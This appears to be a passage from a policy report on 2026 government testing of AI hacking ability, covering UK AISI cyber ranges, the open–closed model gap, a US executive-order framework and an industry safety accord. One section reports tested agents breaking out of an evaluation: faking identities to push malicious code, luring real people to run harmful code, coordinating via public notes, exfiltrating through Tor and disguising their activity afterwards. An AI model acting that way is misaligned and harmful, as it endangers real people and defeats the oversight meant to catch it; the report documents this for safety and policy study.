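Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which would partly make up for V4 Pro's weaker skills.

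### What a short gap means

An arrangement that covers only closed models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not for long. If every American developer let governments test its models and withheld any that could carry out serious cyber-attacks, but the gap stayed at four to seven months, people could still soon download a model with similar abilities. No company could monitor or ban that model's users, or withdraw the model.

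The gap between open and closed models may not stay constant. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in hacking ability, and UK AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict how soon open models would follow. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, had not caught up by July. The best closed models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 software-attack tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole cyber range in one of ten attempts.

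The institutes published those results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot put the model online and before its planned release of the weights, so Moonshot could still have changed its plans in response. The institutes could run only a limited selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but governments have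 also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Testing closed models is still useful because it shows defenders what open models may be able to do several months later. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 software flaws. Those organisations then had a few months to fix them before attackers could download a comparable tool.

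To test open models, the institutes must keep up with a fast release schedule. In November 2026 Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes it as the world's largest open model. In early December the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of published assessments was still GLM-5.3.

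## British tests of hacking ability in 2026

By early 2026, many of the hacking tests that UK AISI had used on Sonnet and o1 in 2024 were too easy for the best closed models, and the institute was building harder ones. In April it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. In July, agents that the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations, and UK AISI stopped its riskiest tests for about two months.

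### From single exercises to a whole network

The basic test is still an exercise in which an agent must find a hidden flag. UK AISI sorts these exercises into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives each model's average success rate at each level. This measure is stricter than the Pass@10 scores of 2024, which required only one success in ten attempts. Recent models get five attempts at each exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two upper ones.

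A flag exercise tests one skill at a time. Someone who breaks into a company has to combine dozens of steps across many machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. A cyber range imitates this with a simulated network that contains a chain of weaknesses. Testers place an agent on the network and give it a goal, such as taking over the whole network. The agent has to work out which machines are there, get into one, use what it finds to reach the next, and carry on without human help. Testers count the steps it completes, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score.

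UK AISI had two such ranges in April 2026. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The institute credits SpecterOps, a private security firm, with helping to design and build its ranges, in a testimonial on the firm's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

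Long chains are hard on an unreliable model. Suppose that a model completes each step with probability q and that the steps are independent. The probability of completing all 32 is q^32. For a model that gets through nine steps in ten, this is

0.9^32 = 0.034

or about one attempt in 29. To finish the range 30% of the time, the model would need q = 0.3^(1/32), or about 0.963. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent can go back and try again, so the formula is only an illustration. But it does explain why a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap on a range. Raising q from 0.963 to 0.984 would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

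### Results for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its test results later that month. The testers could use the model, though the public could not. They explicitly directed it to attack and gave it access to the target network.

On expert-level flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Both models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its score is a lower bound.

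Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the completion rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a better guide to how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because it also takes the failed attempts into account.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary office systems, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

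The ranges were also easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and an agent was not penalised for setting off alarms, which a real intruder has to avoid. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

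In May the institute published results for a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could have been luck. If two equally good versions each completed the range a little under half the time, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress, since no model had completed that range before.

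Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April, and says the stronger one completed Cooling Tower. If this is right, some companies were already using the stronger version when UK AISI published its first results, which were for the weaker one. OpenAI had likewise supplied an early version of o1 for testing in 2024. The public may not learn for some time how the version tested differs from the one in use.

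OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges, within about a month of the first. UK AISI also uses flag exercises to measure how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

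### Exploiting flaws and finding them

To attack software, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in both skills. In a review published on 11 June, Epoch AI checked each claim against the public evidence and found much better support for the one about writing exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some people had thought the two models were roughly equal, partly because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview. Several older benchmarks had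 also become too easy to show a difference between the models.

Epoch AI's index includes UK AISI's capture-the-flag exercises and ranges, and the ranges account for some of the jump, so the review is not fully independent confirmation of the British results. However, Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose tasks are based on real flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. These gains are probably the best evidence that the improvement was not limited to the institute's simulated networks.

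There was no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This may be weaker evidence for Mythos Preview than it looks, because Anthropic was also offering organisations up to $100 million in credits to use the model. They may have found more flaws largely because they searched much more, in which case an older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

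Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

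The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This shows less than it may seem to, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest practical advantage was raising fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. This could still matter a great deal to a small team of maintainers, who have to check every report by hand.

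### Project Glasswing and the restricted release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted companies that maintain important software to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not selling.

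Anthropic alone decided to restrict the release. UK AISI had no power to require this, and it published its results after Anthropic had announced the restriction, so there is no public evidence that they influenced the decision. The results did provide outside support for Anthropic's claim that its model was too dangerous to release, which many people distrusted. Such a claim also advertises the product, but UK AISI had no motive to advertise it and had run the same cyber ranges on other companies' models. Its results also limited the claim, because they showed a danger only to poorly defended networks.

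Epoch AI's findings support Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public better than its decision to give it to defenders. There is strong evidence of a jump in the model's skill at building exploits, which is the main reason to withhold it. The case for giving it to defenders depends more on its skill at finding flaws, where the gain over older and cheaper models is unclear. Glasswing may have been useful mainly because it got large organisations to search their software at all.

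The restriction caused only a short delay on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed a range within weeks, and Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July. The delay was probably longer for exploits, where Kimi K3 was still well behind.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyber-attacks by late September. This could mean that the restriction worked, but it could equally mean that attackers were slow to adopt new tools or that victims had not yet noticed attacks.

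### Agents that acted outside the test

UK AISI had some warning that its agents might not stay within a test. In April 2026 its engineers put an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and found that it could work out the institute's name and infer who was operating it. The institute published a report on cheating in its cyber tests on 21 July, four days before the incident began.

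AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a routine exercise that compared an existing range with a new one. Staff ran seven models 122 times in total. They gave the agents open access to the internet so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. Both choices were common among testers.

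In ten of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages to real people to get them to run harmful code, and one left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found these notes and used the accounts and files it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being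 careful.

Going by the figures, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a given run. The runs were not independent, because later agents built on what earlier ones had left, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

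The institute discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The report describes this as exactly the kind of behaviour the institute exists to bring to light "in a controlled evaluation". That description is generous, because the exercise was not designed to look for such behaviour and the controls did not keep it away from the public.

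Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that same summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

### What caused the behaviour

UK AISI says the agents did this because they were trying to complete their assigned task. It had not told them to deceive anyone. It had also not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably, needed that instruction. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the challenge appear to the agent to have no solution within the rules.

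One could conclude from this that the test was at fault and that the behaviour is weak evidence about the models, because most users do not switch off a model's filters, give it an apparently impossible hacking task and leave it alone on the internet for days. The institute warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. It could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

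But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. After someone publicly challenged the agent that approached the open-source project, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Even if the agents believed the people were fictional, that would be a poor defence for a system that other organisations use on the real internet. In October the AI Security Institute published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, and its title called the behaviour an alignment failure.

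### The pause and the new rules

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency. It could now resume most of its testing, though its security work was not finished.

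The first change requires staff to justify internet access for each test. Previously, a cyber range could have it by default. The institute also planned controls that allow only some connections. The second change was live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. The logs of the July runs had contained the evidence, but staff read them only after the alarm.

The third change was to the design of the tests. Staff are to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works. Broken tasks distorted scores in the network's joint exercises a year earlier, and they can also be dangerous when an agent keeps looking for another way to complete them.

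Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents in July, and Reuters reported on 31 August that the company had resumed them with new safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it works with outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

These are sensible precautions, but they give developers another reason to limit what a government institute can do. A company might refuse a permissive test because it is dangerous or because the result could be embarrassing, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. A tester with better security could at least argue more strongly against the refusal.

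### Do offline tests understate ability?

A model tested without internet access may do worse than it would for an attacker, who can let it download tools and read technical documentation. UK AISI gave its agents open internet access before the incident for this reason. If it now cut off access completely, a model might fail on a range only because it lacked a tool that anyone can download.

Internet access can also make a score too high, as when GPT-5 looked up solutions to Cybench challenges. Removing it therefore has two opposite effects on the score, and the net effect will differ from test to test.

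The institute says that cyber tests need realism, and its new controls are meant to preserve as much of it as possible while preventing agents from reaching real targets. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations. The incident report does not estimate how much ability a restricted test would miss. Measuring this directly would require running the same range with and without open access, and the open runs would recreate the danger. A safer method would be to copy common tools and documentation into the simulated network, although a real attacker would still have more to choose from.

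Missing tools also matter less to a model that can make its own, as the institute's next major test showed.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had a planted weak path for the model to discover. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted path, so a model had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended.

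AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. A month earlier, the Trump administration had reportedly withdrawn a request that American developers stop giving Britain such early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The table's figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

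| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Cost of a median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78% (0.05^(1/12)) at 95% confidence. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker because its count leaves out any runs that did not finish.

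As well as using known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". UK AISI had spent five months on the range, which failed to rank the best models the first time it was used. When one model never solves a range and its successors always do, the results show that the successors have passed a threshold, but not how far past it they are.

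*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reached a more cautious conclusion. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results may be compatible, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy follows many but not all good security practices. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Organisations that watch their networks closely may therefore still have a good chance of catching such a model.

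This disagreement matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI now says its results support the view that both models meet the threshold. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second route, since the models had to find their own way through a secured network. But it is a single simulated network and provides much less evidence for the first route.

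The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. The NCSC urged them to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not expect the same help. Users of open-weight models can remove such safeguards themselves. If open models remain four to seven months behind, the gap the institute estimated in July, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between about March and June 2027. The date is very uncertain, because a jump this large could change the gap.

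## The American voluntary testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the companies. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete, but it has not published the text, so the order is still the best evidence of how the testing works.

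Trump had postponed a similar order in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the period for government review shrank from 90 days to 30 before the signing, which Politico called a victory for the industry.

### What the order covers

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides only for tests of hacking ability. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop these classified tests and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone produce a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISSI could presumably still test it under its own agreements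 with companies.

A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered, and may have no other way to find out because the threshold is classified. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic ran Glasswing itself.

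The 30-day period in the order comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public might not get the model until much later. News reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, and a company that allowed only three would still comply with the order. Whether that is enough depends on the test, since UK AISI has needed anything from a few days to several weeks.

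The order gives access to "the Federal Government" without naming the agency that would run the tests. It doesn't mention CAISSI, then still called CAISI, and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the centre's absence from the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Yet Reuters described the centre in October as playing a role in the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had also reported that the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way. It seems likely that the NSA sets the threshold and CAISSI does some of the testing, but no public document confirms this.

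### What follows a bad result

The order sets no consequence for a bad test result. A company could delay the release, add safeguards or limit the model to trusted partners, but it could also release the model as planned. The order also bars reading its testing section as authority to require a licence for releasing AI models.

That protection limits only what the testing section authorises, and the government has other powers. The best evidence is Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened the American non-profit's lawsuit. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access to both models.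 The government had never before used this export-control power to control access to an AI model. It first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but may not know first-hand.

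A company deciding in August whether to join the framework would have known what had happened to Anthropic in June. It could lawfully refuse, but may have felt unsafe doing so. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to the lasting procedures behind it, including the NSA's tests and the review period before release.

Still, Protect Democracy goes beyond its evidence when it claims that the executive branch now decides which models may be released. Both of its examples date from June, before the framework was finished, and the complaint links neither to a test result. There is no public evidence that the framework itself has stopped a release.

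Some of the voluntary cooperation also depends on Congress. The order created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies are more willing to share information about these flaws because a 2015 law gives them some protection from liability. That law was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and a senior official said at the launch that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

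### Attempts to obtain the text

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials took companies through the final version at a staff-level meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that reviewed it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and Nvidia's staff also took part. The companies that attended have not necessarily agreed to submit models, and the government has not published a list of participants.

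Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to release the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication. Axios also could not establish who the trusted partners were or whether a foreign government could be one. The second question became more pressing in the autumn, when the administration reportedly asked developers to stop giving Britain early access.

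Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued four agencies on 1 September, and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. The first documents came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the White House's science office, nearly all of them blacked out, which revealed little more than the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

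The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that it has released them since.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The administration has said little in public to justify the secrecy. An official told Axios only that the government was not going to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

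There are better reasons for keeping parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. A foreign government could learn from the tests which kinds of attack worry the NSA, and perhaps which ones the NSA can carry out. Companies may also share more if they can rely on confidentiality, which the order directs officials to provide. Other testing arrangements, including the American agreements of 2024, are also partly secret.

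However, most of these reasons apply to the tests and the threshold, which the order already classifies and which Protect Democracy is not asking for. The group wants the framework's procedures, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing how many days' notice a company must give, for example, would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold a particular company's terms, but a government can black out a company's trade secrets without hiding the rules that apply to everyone.

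Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticizes the White House for largely leaving open-source developers out of the preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar objections from smaller laboratories, and a warning from critics that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. A company outside the process must choose whether to opt in without having read the terms. Trusted partners also get an advantage, since a security firm with early access to the best model can look for flaws before its competitors can.

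The lack of oversight is a more serious problem. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that Congress cannot supervise a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify". It adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Even someone who trusts this administration should be uneasy about a system in which officials could treat two companies differently without outsiders being able to tell.

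Secrecy may also make the tests worse. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and by late August both OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The outside evaluators cannot know whether the government's tests cover this behaviour. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would learn neither the criteria for an evaluation nor the reasoning behind its outcome. Government testers make mistakes, as Singapore's institute found in 2024 when two other institutes ran the same mathematics test. A wrong score is less likely to be discovered if the evaluation is secret.

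The administration could meet most of these objections by publishing the procedures and keeping the tests classified. It has not explained why it won't.

### CAISSI and the White House

While the framework took shape, CAISI, which had done most of the government's public testing, was losing control of its own work. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. Around the time of the firing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

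Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, that in June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while officials put the executive order into effect. The pause cannot have covered everything, because the centre published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July and later assessed GLM-5.3. It may have applied mainly to American models. There could be an innocent reason for this, since American companies share their models under confidentiality terms, while anyone can download the Chinese ones. But an American agency is now publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models after going quiet about American ones.

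On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press said in a story carried by ABC News that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The two stories probably describe the same change, though the arrangement in the second sounds looser than a transfer.

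An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. CAISSI is still officially part of the Commerce Department, and its organisation chart would not show who had seen a draft report or asked for changes. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Their concern is plausible because the White House also promotes American AI companies. Officials who want a leading American model to beat its Chinese rivals would find it awkward if tests showed the model was dangerous.

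Even before the change, the centre answered to a commerce secretary who had used its DeepSeek evaluation to declare that American AI dominates, so it was never as independent as a court. NIST's reputation for technical neutrality and the habit of publishing results were the main protections for its work, and the pause weakened that habit. The former officials described a reporting line, but the published account contains no example of a suppressed or rewritten result.

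Some people see an advantage in moving the small centre closer to the president, because it could gain more influence and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. Britain's UK AISI is itself part of a government department, but it publishes much of its work on named American and Chinese models, so outsiders can judge whether it treats them alike.

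The government's reply did not address the concern about interference. A White House official had told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions. This explains why the change might be convenient, but it offers no protection against interference. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions. It pointed to a new task force on AI and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership".

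Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that expects the government to test its models has some interest in a competent tester, and a well-regarded tester can make the company's safety claims more believable.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and published a set of safety promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call the document "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while others call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI.

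Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, which is separate from the framework. A company could join either one without the other. Microsoft already had a testing agreement with CAISI and had attended the August briefing, so staying out of the accord did not mean it was refusing government tests.

The accord has four points, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarises as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives more detail:

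1. Each company adopts controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. It gives its own oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not.
3. It has independent outsiders assess its work.
4. An independent committee of its board reviews internal reports on how the controls are working.

The second point addresses a problem that became public on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Employees who see a danger need a way to stop a test or a release, which a government tester who comes for a few weeks can't provide.

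In other respects the accord is narrower than the White House commitments of 2023, which included sharing information with governments. None of the four points, as these accounts describe them, gives a government agency access to a model. Unlike the executive order, however, the points cover abilities other than hacking.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase for a promise without legal force, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a comparison to a constitution, but courts can enforce a constitution. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation and the president's displeasure. That displeasure could be costly for a company that needs government contracts or export permission, but it depends more on the president's mood than on the accord's wording.

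Trump also listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that the list omitted the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, including by breaking promises. The agencies Trump named are better suited to pursuing criminals who misuse a model than to checking whether its developer has hired an auditor.

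Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. Testing is difficult, but governments have been doing it for more than two years, and the British and American institutes had already found flaws that the developers' own engineers had missed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". The Cato Institute, which had attacked the hidden framework in August, responded much more favourably to a published agreement among companies. Writing for the institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left important questions open.

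Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took the opposite view. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His argument is strongest where safety conflicts with speed. Even if all six companies promise to be careful, one that delays a release loses customers to the others, and the accord does not compensate it. But legislation was unlikely in the short term. Trump opposed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Without the accord, there would probably have been no federal agreement that autumn.

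### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Part of the task force's job is to put the accord into practice.

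The Force has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By mid-October it had started work under a 120-day deadline, which would fall around mid-February 2027. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force cannot fine a company that ignores this instruction, so any real penalty would have to come from an agency with its own legal powers, such as the export-control bureau that acted against Anthropic in June.

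The September accord set no deadlines. On 3 December, after the Force met with the six companies, the White House published the deadlines below, as Stan reports.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
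| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
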